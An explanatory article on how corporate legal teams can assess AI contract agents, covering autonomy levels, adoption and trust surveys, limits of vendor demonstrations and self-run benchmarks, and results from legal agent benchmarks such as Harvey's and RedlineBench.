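# How legal teams can judge whether AI contract agents are trustworthy

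## What does an AI contract agent do, and what would it mean to trust one?

An AI contract agent is a system that uses software tools to carry out several steps of contract work, such as reading files, editing a draft, and routing an approval to the right person. It runs on a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. Companies' in-house legal departments have started to use these agents on agreements with customers and suppliers. Departments vary widely in how much they let an agent do before a lawyer reviews its work.

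### From request to signature

A contract usually starts with a request, such as a manager asking to buy software. During intake, the legal team finds out who the supplier is, what the software costs and what data it will hold. Next someone writes a first draft, seldom from scratch. Curl, in *AI is just starting to change the legal profession*, describes how transactional lawyers (the ones who write contracts rather than fight lawsuits) look for earlier contracts to use as a template. Often the supplier sends its own standard terms instead. The other side answers with a redline, a draft with its proposed changes marked, and the two sides exchange redlines until both accept the text. Then people with authority to commit the company approve the contract, and someone signs it. Fixing a bad clause before signing takes another round of negotiation, but once the contract is signed, the clause binds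 the company.

Negotiators work from a playbook, a written list of the company's preferred terms, acceptable fallbacks and terms that need approval. Suppose a buyer is negotiating a software services agreement worth $200,000 a year. One clause caps each party's liability, which is the amount it can owe the other if something goes wrong. The preferred cap in the buyer's playbook is 12 months' fees, or $200,000. If the supplier resists, the negotiator may accept a cap of 24 months' fees, or $400,000. Uncapped liability needs approval from the general counsel, the company's most senior lawyer.

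Even a rule this short takes some judgement to apply. The supplier might propose 36 months, which the playbook doesn't cover. Or it might keep the 12-month figure but add, two paragraphs later, that the cap does not apply to breaches of confidentiality. The number would still match the playbook, but the buyer would have uncapped exposure for that kind of claim.

A contract tool without the company's own playbook has little to measure a draft against. In-house leaders at an industry breakfast hosted by the legal staffing company Axiom had found generic contract review tools unreliable for this reason, according to Axiom's write-up, *What Legal Leaders Are Learning About Making AI Work* (2026). Writing the playbook takes longer than buyers expect. Axiom's *How The Top Seven Percent Of Legal Teams Prove AI ROI* reports that lawyers at the oilfield services company Weatherford needed bespoke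 playbooks and had a difficult first two months with their new review tool. Six months in, one new hire handled a volume of work that had once required two. Axiom sells help with this kind of setup, so its success stories call for some caution, but it had little reason to invent the difficult first months.

### Assistants, agents and three levels of autonomy

An AI contract agent gets a goal, such as bringing a supplier's draft within the playbook, and works through the steps needed to reach it. It opens the file, finds the liability clause, compares it with the permitted positions, rewrites it, adds a comment for the supplier and sends the result on. With an assistant, a lawyer pastes in the clause, asks whether it fits the playbook, and gets back a written answer that leaves the contract unchanged.

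*LLM Agents in Law* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of academic work, distinguishes agents by their planning, memory and tools. Planning splits a long task into smaller ones, memory keeps the context between stages, and tools let the system consult outside sources such as statutes or case databases instead of relying on its training. The survey presents these features as a remedy for the weaknesses of a bare language model, including invented citations and losing track of long tasks. They may well be, but they also change the consequences of a mistake. An assistant's wrong answer has no effect until a lawyer acts on it, but an agent may already have sent its answer to the supplier. A misreading at an early step also affects every later one. Such agents are on sale, and *Legal Departments Move From Testing AI to Governing It* (PYMNTS, 2026) gives Microsoft's Legal Agent, which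 analyses documents, drafts edits and reviews contracts, as a typical example.

Agents differ in how much they do before a person steps in. Suppose the supplier asks for a 24-month cap. At the lowest level of autonomy, the agent drafts an acceptance, and a lawyer reads it and decides whether to send it. At the middle level, the agent sends the acceptance and the lawyer reviews it afterward. If the agent overlooked the confidentiality exception, the lawyer now has to withdraw a concession the supplier has already seen. At the highest level, the agent accepts the cap, marks the contract as approved and routes it for signature on its own, and nobody reads the clause again unless there is a dispute.

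These levels apply to individual decisions, so the same agent can approve standard confidentiality agreements on its own but only propose wording on liability. The decisions an agent may make without asking anyone are its delegated authority, a term companies also use for employees. Some decisions should stay outside that authority however well the agent performs.

### How far autonomy has gone

The most detailed figures come from Icertis' *2026 Legal Outlook* (2026), a survey of 1,000 corporate legal professionals. Icertis, which sells contract management software, commissioned the survey. More than 40% of respondents said that the most sophisticated AI tools in their organisation already complete actions before a human reviews and approves them. In addition, 23% said their AI occasionally handles tasks autonomously with humans in the loop, and nearly 10% said human review is already the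 exception. The press release, Icertis' *Half of Legal Teams Are Poised to Close the Agentic AI Visibility Gap*, adds that respondents work in the United States and that 46% mainly use AI as an assistive tool. The release calls this 46% "the vast majority", although it is less than half.

The 40% figure is hard to interpret. "Completes actions" could mean that an agent emailed a redline to a supplier, or only that it proposed one by leaving it in a folder for a lawyer. The question also covered the whole organisation, so the tools may belong to procurement or sales.

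By Icertis' numbers, controls are lagging. Only 23% of legal teams had a comprehensive, documented policy for agents, and 34% thought their general AI policy covered agents well enough. Icertis also asked whether the team would know within 24 hours if an agent acted without the right people involved. In response, 39% were very confident that they had real-time visibility into what their agents do. Another 39% said they would probably catch the action, but only afterwards, and 8% said it could go unnoticed for days or weeks. Noticing late is tolerable when an agent has left a clumsy comment in a draft, but useless when it has signed a contract.

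Only 26% were very confident that their team's AI is accurate enough for high-stakes decisions. Since 40% work somewhere with tools that act first, at least 14% of respondents work in such a place and lack that confidence in their own team's AI.

Icertis has a commercial interest in these findings. It concludes that contract data should be used to govern agents, and LawNext (2026), a legal technology news site, pointed out that Icertis is in a position to sell that solution. The published report gives no sampling method or fieldwork dates. Paragon Legal (2026), a staffing firm with different commercial interests, found that 56% of organisations lack formal AI governance. That is at least compatible with the 23% figure, since a policy specifically for agents is narrower than formal AI governance.

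Better evidence would come from a survey by a body that sells no contract software, such as the Association of Corporate Counsel, the professional association of in-house lawyers. Its *The Changing C-Suite* (2026), produced with the consultancy FTI Consulting, surveyed 1,049 chief legal officers in 43 countries and found that 36% of departments were actively deploying generative AI. About six weeks later, FTI Consulting's *AI Adoption in Corporate Legal Departments Doubles* (2026), produced with the software company Relativity, found that 87% of general counsel reported AI use in their teams. The figures differ because the surveys asked different people about different things, "active deployment" and "use", not because legal departments more than doubled their use of AI between January and March. By late September, the association's own figure for departments deploying AI was 85%, according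 to Law360 Pulse's *What In-House Candidates Want To Know About Cos.' AI Plans*.

Most departments use AI for something. In FTI Consulting's survey, 83% were using or trying generative AI for summaries, 63% for identifying contract clauses and 37% for first-pass review. Most of that is assistant work. Use within a department can also be limited. Axiom's *Legal AI is Everywhere* (2026), a survey of 528 in-house leaders, found that two-thirds of teams run general-purpose AI in its default configuration. In *How To Implement Legal AI*, Axiom reports that fewer than one in five team members use the company's licensed tools daily.

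None of these figures shows how often an agent acts on a contract before a lawyer reads it. The closest non-vendor source is a survey by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. Bloomberg Law's *Most In-House Litigation Teams Using Advanced AI, Despite Risks* (2026) reports that more than six in ten respondents to that survey deploy customised generative and agentic tools, but those respondents handle litigation, and the figure doesn't separate agents from other tools. World Commerce & Contracting, an association for people who manage contracts, released its 2026 AI study jointly with Icertis (2026), so that study isn't independent of the vendor. The vendor's numbers are therefore almost the only ones on contract autonomy, and they are best read as a rough sign that some teams have let agents act first. They don't show that the change has gone as far as executives expected. In September 2025,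 53% of the executives in an earlier Icertis survey believed that agents would negotiate customer or supplier deals for their business within a year.

### Trust as justified reliance

Survey results vary even more on trust than on use. Ironclad (2026), another seller of contract software, announced that 99% of lawyers trust using AI. Wheway (2026), in *‘We now ask the AI first’*, reports that close to 60% of senior in-house lawyers in the UK and Europe consider AI a reliable resource "completely" or "a lot". Legal Cheek's *Lawyers are using AI despite lacking trust in it, research finds* (2026) covers a survey by the recruitment firm Paragon, in which one lawyer in five placed high trust in AI-generated legal work.

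These results may not conflict, because none of the questions specifies a task. The same lawyer can be happy to let AI summarise a contract but refuse to let it approve one. Paragon's respondents ranked document classification among the most automated functions, but 45% said final contract approval was off-limits.

A feeling of trust also doesn't show that the trust is deserved. The American Arbitration Association's *Trust in Legal AI Grows with Experience* (2026) reports that arbitration professionals who regularly use AI trust it significantly more than those who don't. This could be because regular users have learned that it works, because people who trusted it from the start became the regular users, or because people stop checking a tool they use every day.

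A more useful definition of trust is justified reliance, meaning that the team relies on the agent and has evidence that its errors in this work are few and small enough for the company to bear. The evidence has to concern a specific task, type of contract and level of autonomy, so there is no single answer to whether an agent is trustworthy. The buyer's legal team can instead ask whether the agent may accept a liability cap of up to 24 months' fees, in software agreements worth no more than $200,000 a year, and send the redline before a lawyer has read it. Evidence could justify allowing this and still give the team no grounds for letting the agent approve the same contract alone or handle a construction contract. A vendor's demonstration is weak evidence for any of these uses.

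Three requirements make such reliance easier to justify. The agent's reasoning should be checkable, so a lawyer can catch a mistake without redoing the whole review. If the agent accepts a 24-month cap, it should point to the supplier's clause and the playbook entry it applied, and list any exceptions to the cap that it found. This only helps if the explanation is faithful, meaning that it reports what actually produced the decision rather than a merely plausible justification.

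The agent also needs to escalate, which means stopping and passing a decision to a named person with the facts needed to make it. That keeps the agent from improvising when its instructions don't cover a situation. For the 36-month proposal, a good escalation would give the general counsel the clause, the $600,000 it implies and the playbook's $400,000 limit. If the agent only flagged the clause with "liability: please review", the lawyer would have to do the whole review.

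There should also be an audit trail, the full record from which a third party can reconstruct a decision. It consists of the inputs, the document versions, the human approvals and the action log, which lists in order what the agent read, searched, wrote, changed and sent. If a confidentiality breach occurs two years after signature and the company discovers the exception to the cap, it will want to find out how the clause got through, who approved it, and which other contracts contain the same mistake. Many companies haven't settled who is responsible. When Icertis asked who would answer for an agent's wrong action outside the legal department, 23% named the team that deployed the agent, 23% the team that manages it, and 22% said it depends.

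An agent also has to be accurate. It can cite the right clause and playbook entry and still misread the clause, and a complete record of its work doesn't fix a bad contract. An agent that escalates every contract is safe, but it saves no work.

Accuracy doesn't make the other requirements redundant either. Suppose an agent handles 500 agreements a year and gets 98% of them right. Ten are wrong, and the team can't tell which ten from the accuracy rate. It needs checking, escalation and records to find them or limit the damage. But if the agent got 150 wrong, the lawyers would spend so much time on corrections that they might as well review the contracts themselves.

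## What does a vendor's demonstration prove?

A legal team often first sees a contract agent in a sales demonstration. The vendor opens a supplier's draft, and in about a minute the agent finds an uncapped liability clause, checks it against a playbook, inserts a cap of 12 months' fees and writes a polite comment to the supplier. The vendor prepared this task and has already watched the agent complete it.

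The demonstration proves that the feature exists, which buyers can't assume, and that it works on at least one input. Leong's post for the contract review company Ivo, *52% of legal professionals find it difficult to evaluate legal AI vendors*, quotes a lawyer running a formal tender who found that some proposed products "were still in the ideation phase". A live run on a real file makes it unlikely that a product is still at that stage. It also lets lawyers check practical details, for example whether the edits appear as tracked changes in Word. But the buyer mostly wants to know whether the feature will work on other inputs, the drafts that suppliers will send next month.

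### Old software with a new label

A demonstration may not show that the product is an agent. The research firm Gartner (2025) uses the term "agent washing" for rebranding assistants, chatbots and scripted automation as agents. It estimated that only about 130 of the thousands of companies claiming to sell agents actually did. Gartner's announcement gives no method for that estimate and is more than a year old, so I would conclude from it only that such rebranding is common.

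Legal software has the same problem. Artificial Lawyer's *Stop Calling Workflows ‘Agents’* (2025), a guide on a legal technology news site, classes most "agentic" legal products as assistants, although vendors present them as able to run unattended. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Agent Washed*, a law firm's webcast, describes many so-called agents as little more than chatbots with task templates.

A fixed script and a real agent can produce the same redline on a rehearsed contract. But if, for example, the supplier's draft refers to a security schedule that nobody attached, an agent can search for it or ask for it, while a script may move on to the next clause. The buyer can ask which steps ran without a person. Chandrasekhar, Pedersen and colleagues, in *Agent Washing*, note that a claim such as "reviews contracts" is concrete enough to compare with the product's failure rates and the amount of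 human involvement. They are lawyers writing about companies that mislead investors, but the comparison is just as useful to a customer.

### Why results may drop on the buyer's own contracts

The vendor chooses the contract for the demonstration and has good reason to choose a clean one, probably a Word file with numbered clauses and a single liability section. The buyer's files include scanned PDFs, amendments to amendments, and supplier forms in which an exception to the liability cap appears two paragraphs below it. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 language models on finding risky clauses in commercial contracts, and correctness was significantly lower on longer and less common clauses. A demonstration on an easy contract therefore leaves out the work that models do worst.

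The vendor usually supplies the playbook for a demonstration too, and can reword an entry until the agent applies it correctly. It would also fill gaps before the meeting, such as the missing rule on a 36-month cap. Companies write their own playbooks for colleagues who already know what "reasonable" means in their business. Rewording entries and filling gaps can take a customer weeks, as Weatherford's lawyers found.

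Language models can also answer the same request differently from one run to the next, and a demonstration shows only one run. An agent that gets seven contracts in ten right has a 70% chance of succeeding on a single unrehearsed contract, but only about a 17% chance of getting five in a row right, if its mistakes are independent. A vendor can improve on the 70% by choosing a contract that the agent got right in rehearsal.

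Salespeople have little reason to include a contract that the agent should hand to a lawyer. If the agent correctly stops at a 36-month cap and writes to the general counsel, it looks to an audience as if the product got stuck. So the demonstration shows the agent finishing the job, and the buyer doesn't learn whether it would have stopped at 36 months or accepted the cap as close enough.

The buyer is also unlikely to see the action log of a failed run. The log of a successful run is easy to follow because every step led to the right answer. After a failure, a lawyer has to find the step that went wrong. Thomson Reuters (2026), which sells legal AI, points out that an agent's result can look coherent even when it rests on an earlier error. For example, if the agent opened last year's playbook, its redline might look competent, and the lawyer could catch the mistake only if the log recorded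 the playbook version.

In January 2026 Ivo surveyed 50 in-house professionals, and Leong reports that 52% found legal AI tools difficult to evaluate, while 22% found it easy. Eight people (16%) named the difference between a demonstration and actual use as a main frustration, and seven (14%) complained of overpromising, which is too few to show much about how common either complaint is. Ivo sells a contract review tool, and the post recommends vendors who supply benchmarking data, which Ivo went on to do that spring. The respondents' comments are more useful. One senior counsel said that hallucination and legal accuracy seemed "nearly impossible to evaluate without redoing all of the work manually". The people who found evaluation easy had clear criteria and could try the tool on their own work.

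### Benchmarks that vendors run themselves

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method. It is better evidence than a demonstration because it covers many cases and produces a score that competitors can dispute. But when a vendor runs the benchmark, it also chooses the tasks, configures the competing products and picks the grader.

LegalOn's *The Contract Review Benchmark* (2026) compares the company's review product with 11 AI models on 21 guidelines. One guideline requires a confidentiality agreement to define the purpose for which the parties share information. An AI judge compared two unlabelled reviews at a time and chose the better one. AI judges tend to favour whichever answer comes first, so LegalOn ran every comparison in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the same system both times. Across 3,282 comparisons, its product ranked first on all 21 types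 of provision. On the Elo scale, a rating system borrowed from chess, it finished 87 points above the next model and more than 400 above the best GPT model. By the usual Elo formula, an 87-point lead means winning about 62% of the comparisons that had a winner, and a 400-point lead about 91%.

Reversing the order is good practice, and outside research supports judging work in pairs. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that pairwise comparisons recovered quality rankings much better than scoring against a list of criteria, with both human and AI graders.

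How the rivals were set up is a bigger problem. LegalOn's product checks each guideline separately, in about 21 parallel checks per contract. The rivals got the whole contract with all the guidelines and had to mark each guideline met or unmet in a single pass. LegalOn calls this the standard approach in most in-house teams but cites no evidence. A fairer test would have given the same models one guideline at a time, which a legal team could arrange without buying LegalOn. *LegalOn 2026 Contract Review Benchmark* (Melli, 2026), a June revision by the company's vice president of AI, even attributes the rivals' failures to how people deploy them, not to insufficient intelligence.

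LegalOn also chose the guidelines, which it calls "precision-critical", and it doesn't name the judge. It says legal experts checked a sample of the verdicts and found strong agreement, but gives no figure.

A preference also doesn't show how often the winner is right. *GPT-5.5 Takes a Step Forward* (Melli, 2026) scored two models against human answers on 494 decisions. GPT-5.4 got 80.2% right and GPT-5.5 got 77.1%, under what Melli calls "naive one-shot prompting". The post doesn't include a score for LegalOn's own product, which is the number a buyer would most want.

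Ivo's *Contract Review Comparison* tested the company's product against Claude for Word (Anthropic's assistant inside Microsoft Word) and a lawyer with eight years' experience at a large US firm. Each reviewed the same 19 real, anonymised contracts, and three attorneys scored the reviews from 1 to 10 without knowing who had produced them. The lawyer averaged 4.56, Ivo 4.52 and Claude 3.50.

Ivo concludes that its product is comparable to an accomplished lawyer, but all three scored below the middle of the scale. Artificial Lawyer's *Claude For Word Is Weak, Suggests Ivo* (2026) remarks that none of the scores look amazing. Perhaps the judges were strict, or the lawyer, who spent about 32 minutes on each contract, was in a hurry. Without knowing what a 4.5 meant to the judges, a buyer can't tell whether either redline was fit to send. With only 19 contracts and one lawyer, a gap of 0.04 points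 is too small to show a real difference.

Ivo supplied the playbook to its own product as system configuration and to Claude as a user prompt, and it tried only one prompt configuration for Claude. Ivo's report discloses this and says that the comparison reflects realistic use and isn't a controlled test of the models. But in a press release, Ivo (2026) called the study an "independent, third-party benchmark", although the report says that Ivo conducted it.

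GC AI's *In-House Legal Bench* covers legal work more broadly, with 100 tasks and over 1,200 pass-or-fail criteria. An AI judge decided whether each answer met each criterion. GC AI's product met 86.8% of the criteria, against 79.8% for ChatGPT, 68.4% for Claude and 57.5% for Gemini. Only 13 tasks involved contract analysis, and on those the figures were 82.7%, 72.8%, 66.3% and 42.9%, in the same order. With about 12 criteria per task, even the top-scoring product missed roughly two per contract task on average.

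Six of GC AI's own attorneys wrote the tasks and the answer keys, and the company uses the results to improve its product. That is sensible engineering, but it lets GC AI tune its product to the test it reports. The criteria also include tone and appropriate depth, where a high score may only reflect the makers' own preferences. GC AI scored some answers by hand and reports "substantial alignment" with the judge, but again gives no number. Each task was one prompt and one response, so the benchmark doesn't test how an agent behaves over many steps. Neither LegalOn's criteria nor Ivo's include a separate score for escalating the right cases.

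### Why every publisher came first

All three companies' products beat the general-purpose models they were tested against. Buyers would expect that if the products were better, but they would see roughly the same results if the products were no better and only the winners published, since a company that loses its own benchmark has little reason to announce it. Selection can also happen earlier, when a company decides which guidelines or tasks count.

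I think both are at work. Anthropic says in a customer case study that Claude powers the "intelligence layer" of GC AI's product, yet GC AI scored 18 points above Claude. Much of that gap probably comes from what GC AI built around the model, though some could come from other models it uses or from tuning the product to GC AI's own answer keys. Testers with less stake in the result haven't found specialised tools winning so consistently. According to HumanSignal, the founder of the benchmarking group Legalbenchmarks.ai expected specialised legal tools to beat general ones but got varied results.

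The vendors' best reply is that nobody buys a bare model. In *What Legal AI Benchmarks Reveal That Model Names Don’t*, a sponsored article, LegalOn's chief executive, Lewis, argues that the software around a model, which he calls a harness, can matter as much as the model. On this view, testing rivals "in their raw form" shows what the harness adds.

In one of Ivo's examples, a playbook preferred Delaware or California law but accepted the law of any reasonable US state where the other side had a real connection. The other side, a Wisconsin company, chose Wisconsin law in its draft. Ivo's product left the clause alone, while Claude and the lawyer both changed it, which used up negotiating leverage on a point the playbook allowed. Ivo picked the example, but it is a good one, because buyers want playbook handling that leaves acceptable clauses alone. Ivo says its latest release also picks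 positions by jurisdiction and compares clauses with the team's past agreements.

This reply is weaker now that general-purpose tools have added legal features. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sends Legal Tech Market Warning With New AI Tool* (2026) reported in February that Anthropic had released a legal plugin that can review contracts. By May, according to Fortune (2026), there were 12 role-specific legal plugins and a version of Claude that carries context across Word, Outlook and other Microsoft programs. A legal team choosing between products should compare LegalOn with one of these general-purpose tools set up with the team's own playbook, which is a harder test than comparing it with a model that has no setup.

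Publishing the test materials helps more than the argument about harnesses. Ivo released every redline and playbook, so a sceptical lawyer can regrade the 19 contracts. GC AI offers examples on request. Outsiders have used such material before. Artificial Lawyer's *OC Repeats Harvey Tests, Says Its GPT-4o ‘Surpasses’ It?* (2024) describes how an engineer at the law firm Osborne Clarke ran sample questions from a benchmark by the legal AI company Harvey. He claimed that his firm's system could surpass Harvey's, though the headline puts a question mark after that claim. Lewis concedes that no benchmark can replace a buyer's test on its own contracts and playbooks.

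| What the vendor presents | What it shows | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| A redline of the vendor's sample contract | The feature exists and works on that file | How the agent handles scans, amendments and unusual clauses |
| Edits that follow the vendor's playbook | The agent can apply clear written positions | Whether it copes with gaps and vague wording in the buyer's playbook |
| One successful run | The agent can succeed | How often it succeeds |
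| A task finished without interruption | The product can complete an easy case | Whether it would escalate a 36-month cap |
| The log of a successful run | The product keeps a log | Whether a lawyer could trace a mistake with it |
| First place in the vendor's own benchmark | The product outscored rivals as the vendor configured them | Whether it would beat a well-configured rival, or how often it would be wrong on the buyer's contracts |

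## How reliable are agents on contract work?

Vendors' benchmarks mainly show which product came first, but a legal team also needs to know how often an agent gets the work right. Three benchmarks from 2026 give some idea. Harvey's Legal Agent Benchmark tests long assignments with many documents, RedlineBench tests negotiations over several rounds, and ContractScrub tests final proofreading. Harvey sells legal AI, and Crosby, a law firm and one of the two companies behind RedlineBench, sells AI-assisted contract work, but neither ranks its own product in the results below.

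Earlier tests used easier tasks. In *Better Call GPT, Comparing Large Language Models Against Lawyers*, Martin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2024) had language models check ten procurement contracts against a playbook. The best model identified the issues as well as outsourced reviewers did, and Martin and colleagues, who worked for the legal software company Onit, announced an "era of LLM dominance in legal contract review". But those models only had to decide whether a contract met a given standard and point to the clause, while a contract agent has to produce the finished document.

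### Long assignments with many documents

*Open-Sourcing Harvey's Long Horizon Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) describes how Harvey built the benchmark's tasks. The agent gets a folder of client files, some of them irrelevant, and an instruction of about 50 words, written the way a law firm partner would write to a junior lawyer. In one task, a fictional client is buying a software company for $458 million. The agent has to search the company's contracts for change-of-control provisions, which give the other party rights (such as ending the contract) if the company is sold, and write a memo for the deal team and the board.

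Experts wrote pass-or-fail criteria for every task. The memo task has 57, covering nine issues that Harvey planted in the files. Each issue has four to nine criteria, such as whether the memo gets the facts right, rates the issue's severity, works out the financial exposure and recommends what to do. The first release had 1,250 tasks and more than 75,000 criteria, or about 60 per task.

There are two ways to turn these criteria into a score. The criterion pass rate is the share of individual criteria that the agent's work meets. The all-pass rate, which Harvey uses as the main score, is the share of tasks in which the work meets every criterion.

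Vals AI's *HLAB-Vals-1.1* (2026) gives results for 120 tasks that Harvey keeps private so that developers can't train their models on them. Vals AI evaluates AI models and lists Harvey as a partner. Two AI judges, GPT 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade each document separately. The final score is the average of their all-pass rates, or the share of tasks on which a model meets every criterion. On 19 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon ranked first. It met 96.3% of the criteria but met every criterion on only 27.1% of the tasks.

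Meta's Muse Ember came second with 25.0%. With 120 tasks, chance could easily move a score by four points, so the order at the top means little. The differences further down are larger, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at an all-pass rate of 16.3% and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 at 9.2%. Argon cost $10.55 per task and took about half an hour, while Muse Ember cost 12 cents and took six minutes. Paying a lawyer to check the work probably costs more than running the agent.

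Harvey's first results were much lower. In May, *Initial Results on Legal Agent Benchmark* (Grupen, Pereyra and Pereyra, 2026) reported all-pass rates of 7.1% for Claude Opus 4.7, the highest, and 2.1% for GPT-5.5. The rise from 7.1% to 27.1% doesn't measure progress, because the test changed too. Harvey has since removed 17 criteria that no agent could meet, each of which had made its task impossible to pass. Vals AI also changed the software around the models. For example, an agent that ran out of room for its working text used to fail the task, but now it continues with a condensed version.

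A leaderboard that shows older and newer models side by side is a better guide to progress. On an earlier version of Mercor's *Harvey LAB* leaderboard, which covers Harvey's public tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8.7% and Claude Opus 5 scored 17.8%. The top score has since reached 27.4%. That figure calls for some caution, because the public set has grown to 1,749 tasks, including some in-house contracting, and anyone can train a model on them.

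Artificial Analysis, another company that evaluates AI models, runs its own version on private tasks. In July, its *Announcing Harvey LAB-AA* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first with 14.2%, and 13 of the 28 models didn't pass a single task. The company's newer *Harvey LAB-AA v1.1 Benchmark* also checks for hallucinations, which are statements the source documents don't support. A document with a serious hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every criterion. Astra for Law 6.2, an OpenAI system with a built-in legal search index, leads the newer benchmark.

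| Who ran the test | AI judges | Best performer | All-pass rate | Criterion pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grupen and colleagues, May 2026 | Several, averaged | Claude Opus 4.7 | 7.1% | Not reported |
| Artificial Analysis, July 2026 | One | Claude Fable 5 | 14.2% | 93.6% |
| Vals AI, November 2026 | Two | Gemini 4 Argon | 27.1% | 96.3% |
| Artificial Analysis, v1.1 | Three, plus hallucination check | Astra for Law 6.2 | 20.8% | 94.4% |

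The rows aren't comparable with one another, but in all of them the best agent fails to complete most tasks.

For a legal team, the benchmark's main limit is that only part of it covers contract work. The private set has five tasks in each of 24 practice areas, including litigation and tax. In corporate mergers and acquisitions, which involves a lot of contract review, Argon met 97.3% of the criteria, close to its overall average. Harvey's commercial position also matters, because it sells software built around other companies' models and may not mind if those models do badly on their own. LawSites, a blog by the legal journalist Bob Ambrogi, notes that Harvey's team and its research partners chose what counts as good legal work.

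### Why 96% of criteria becomes 27% of tasks

Most of the gap between the two pass rates comes from the number of criteria. If every task had 60 criteria and the agent had an independent 96.3% chance of meeting each one, it would meet all 60 about 10% of the time (0.963^60). Argon met all the criteria on 27% of tasks, nearly three times as often.

So the agent's failures probably cluster. It misses about two criteria per task on average, so if 27% of tasks have no misses, the rest must average about three. The way Harvey writes its criteria makes clusters likely, because an agent that overlooks a clause will also miss its severity, the financial exposure and the recommendation. Some tasks may also be harder than others.

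Some tasks have more criteria than others, which also explains part of the result. If half the tasks had 30 criteria and half had 90, the all-pass rate would be about 18% even if errors were independent.

The clustering of mistakes within documents is fairly good news for a reviewer. A lawyer who finds one mistake has reason to check the rest of that document more carefully, and more documents are free of mistakes than the 10% estimate suggests. But the pass rates don't show which documents are free of mistakes.

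Grading errors also have a large effect on the all-pass rate. If a judge wrongly failed 1% of criteria at random, a perfect document with 60 criteria would pass all of them only 55% of the time. Vals AI found that some errors occurred because the judges couldn't see tracked changes in the redlines they were grading. It fixed this but doesn't report the judges' error rate. The true all-pass rate could therefore be higher than 27%, or lower, since judges also sometimes pass work they should fail.

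If errors were independent, an agent would need to meet 99.8% of criteria to reach an all-pass rate of 90%. Raising the share of criteria met from 96% to 98% halves the number of mistakes a lawyer has to find, though the improvement may look small in a vendor's chart.

### Is all-pass grading too strict?

Grupen and colleagues argue that a report identifying eight of ten risks isn't 80% useful, because a missed risk could change the terms of the deal or come to light after it closes. This is convincing for missed risks, but Harvey's criteria also cover formatting, and all-pass grading gives a formatting mistake the same weight as a missed clause.

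Requiring a draft to meet every criterion is too strict when a lawyer will edit it anyway. The lawyer can correct a wrong date in a few seconds, and a draft with three such mistakes still saves a lot of time. Measuring how long the corrections take would be more useful. Artificial Analysis offers a simpler alternative, a near-pass rate, which also counts documents that miss only one or two criteria.

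The criterion pass rate, by contrast, makes drafts look better than they are. A lawyer can correct a mistake quickly only if it is visible. If a memo gives the wrong date for a contract, the lawyer can check it against the contract in a moment. But if the memo leaves out a change-of-control clause on page 40 of the sixth contract, nothing in the memo looks wrong, and the lawyer would have to read the contracts to find the omission. If most of the 4% of criteria that drafts fail are omissions like this, the draft may save hardly any time.

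All-pass grading is the right standard when the agent's work takes effect before anyone reads it. Suppose an agent is authorized to accept a liability cap of 24 months' fees and send the contract for signature. It has to find the cap, notice any exceptions to it, use the current playbook, check that the contract is within the agent's value limit and choose the right signatory. If it overlooks an exception for confidentiality breaches but does the other four correctly, the company has still signed a contract with uncapped exposure for those breaches.

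A team that grades such decisions should include only the requirements that matter. A shorter list is much easier to pass. If an agent meets each criterion 96.3% of the time and its errors are independent, it would meet all of five criteria 83% of the time, but all of sixty only 10% of the time. An all-pass rate therefore means little unless the buyer knows how many criteria it covers.

Buyers should also check which of the two rates a vendor is quoting. *Thomson* (Chen, Parker and colleagues, 2026), a report on Thomson Reuters' own AI model, lists "Harvey LAB" scores of 85.7% for that model and 86.9% for Claude Opus 4.8. On Mercor's all-pass leaderboard, Opus 4.8 scored 9.4%. The Thomson Reuters numbers are almost certainly criterion pass rates, but the main results table labels them only as percentages.

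Even all-pass grading is too lenient in one respect, because Harvey's criteria list what a document should contain. A memo can meet all of them and also describe a clause that doesn't exist. On Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 met 96.0% of the criteria, more than any other model in the top 15, but it averaged 1.68 serious hallucinations per task and its final score was 8.9%. Astra for Law met slightly fewer criteria but averaged 0.03 serious hallucinations per task and scored 20.8%.

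Thomson Reuters (2026), which was promoting a rival benchmark, says pass-or-fail criteria can also miss an answer that cites a real legal authority for a point the authority doesn't support. Criteria could cover this if their writers anticipated it, but the hallucination check doesn't require anyone to predict the particular mistake.

### Negotiating over several rounds

Harvey's tasks test finished work, but a contract negotiation continues after the first draft. Crosby launched RedlineBench in June 2026 with micro1, which supplies AI developers with training data from human experts. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Crosby Starts Contract Benchmark, Launches Agent Research Group* (2026), the two companies wanted to test negotiation as a series of judgement calls, including what to leave alone and how hard to push.

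micro1 describes three simulated negotiations between AgentCo, a start-up that sells HR software, and a much larger customer. In one, the customer sends its standard terms. In another, AgentCo sends its own. The third deal is about ten times larger, and AgentCo's lawyers know that the company must win it. They also have to adapt a general services agreement that doesn't suit software.

Each negotiation has four turns, alternating between the two sides. Attorneys marked up the contract at every turn and wrote criteria for the changes they considered most important. An agent takes over for one turn at a time. It gets the current draft, background on the deal and its own side's playbook, but not the other side's. It returns a redline as a Word file, and three AI judges decide by majority vote whether the redline meets each criterion.

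The four models' scores were close together. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest, 44.4%, and GPT-5.5 the highest, 50.5%, with Gemini 3.5 Flash (45.1%) and Claude Fable 5 (47.3%) in between. These are weighted pass rates on the grading criteria, averaged so that every negotiation turn counts equally. They are much lower than the 96% on Harvey's benchmark, but that benchmark used different models and criteria.

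GPT-5.5's score of 50.5% doesn't mean it is half as good as an attorney, because there is no score for an attorney graded against other attorneys' criteria. That score would probably be well below 100%, since experienced lawyers disagree. Even in Martin and colleagues' simpler test, senior lawyers agreed with one another less than junior lawyers did. micro1 tried to reduce this problem by having several attorneys work on each negotiation, then compared the agents' scores with how strongly the attorneys agreed. On the points with the most agreement, the agents' scores fell to between 30% and 40%, so differences in taste among attorneys can't explain most of the shortfall.

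The agents did worst on the opening turn, when they had an unmarked template. GPT-5.5 scored 30.3% and Opus 4.8 scored 17.9% on that turn, while all four models scored between 50% and 59% on later turns. This matters to a buyer who receives a supplier's standard terms, because the agent may have to find an uncapped liability clause without tracked changes to point to it. The agents had a playbook, so missing instructions can't fully explain the low scores.

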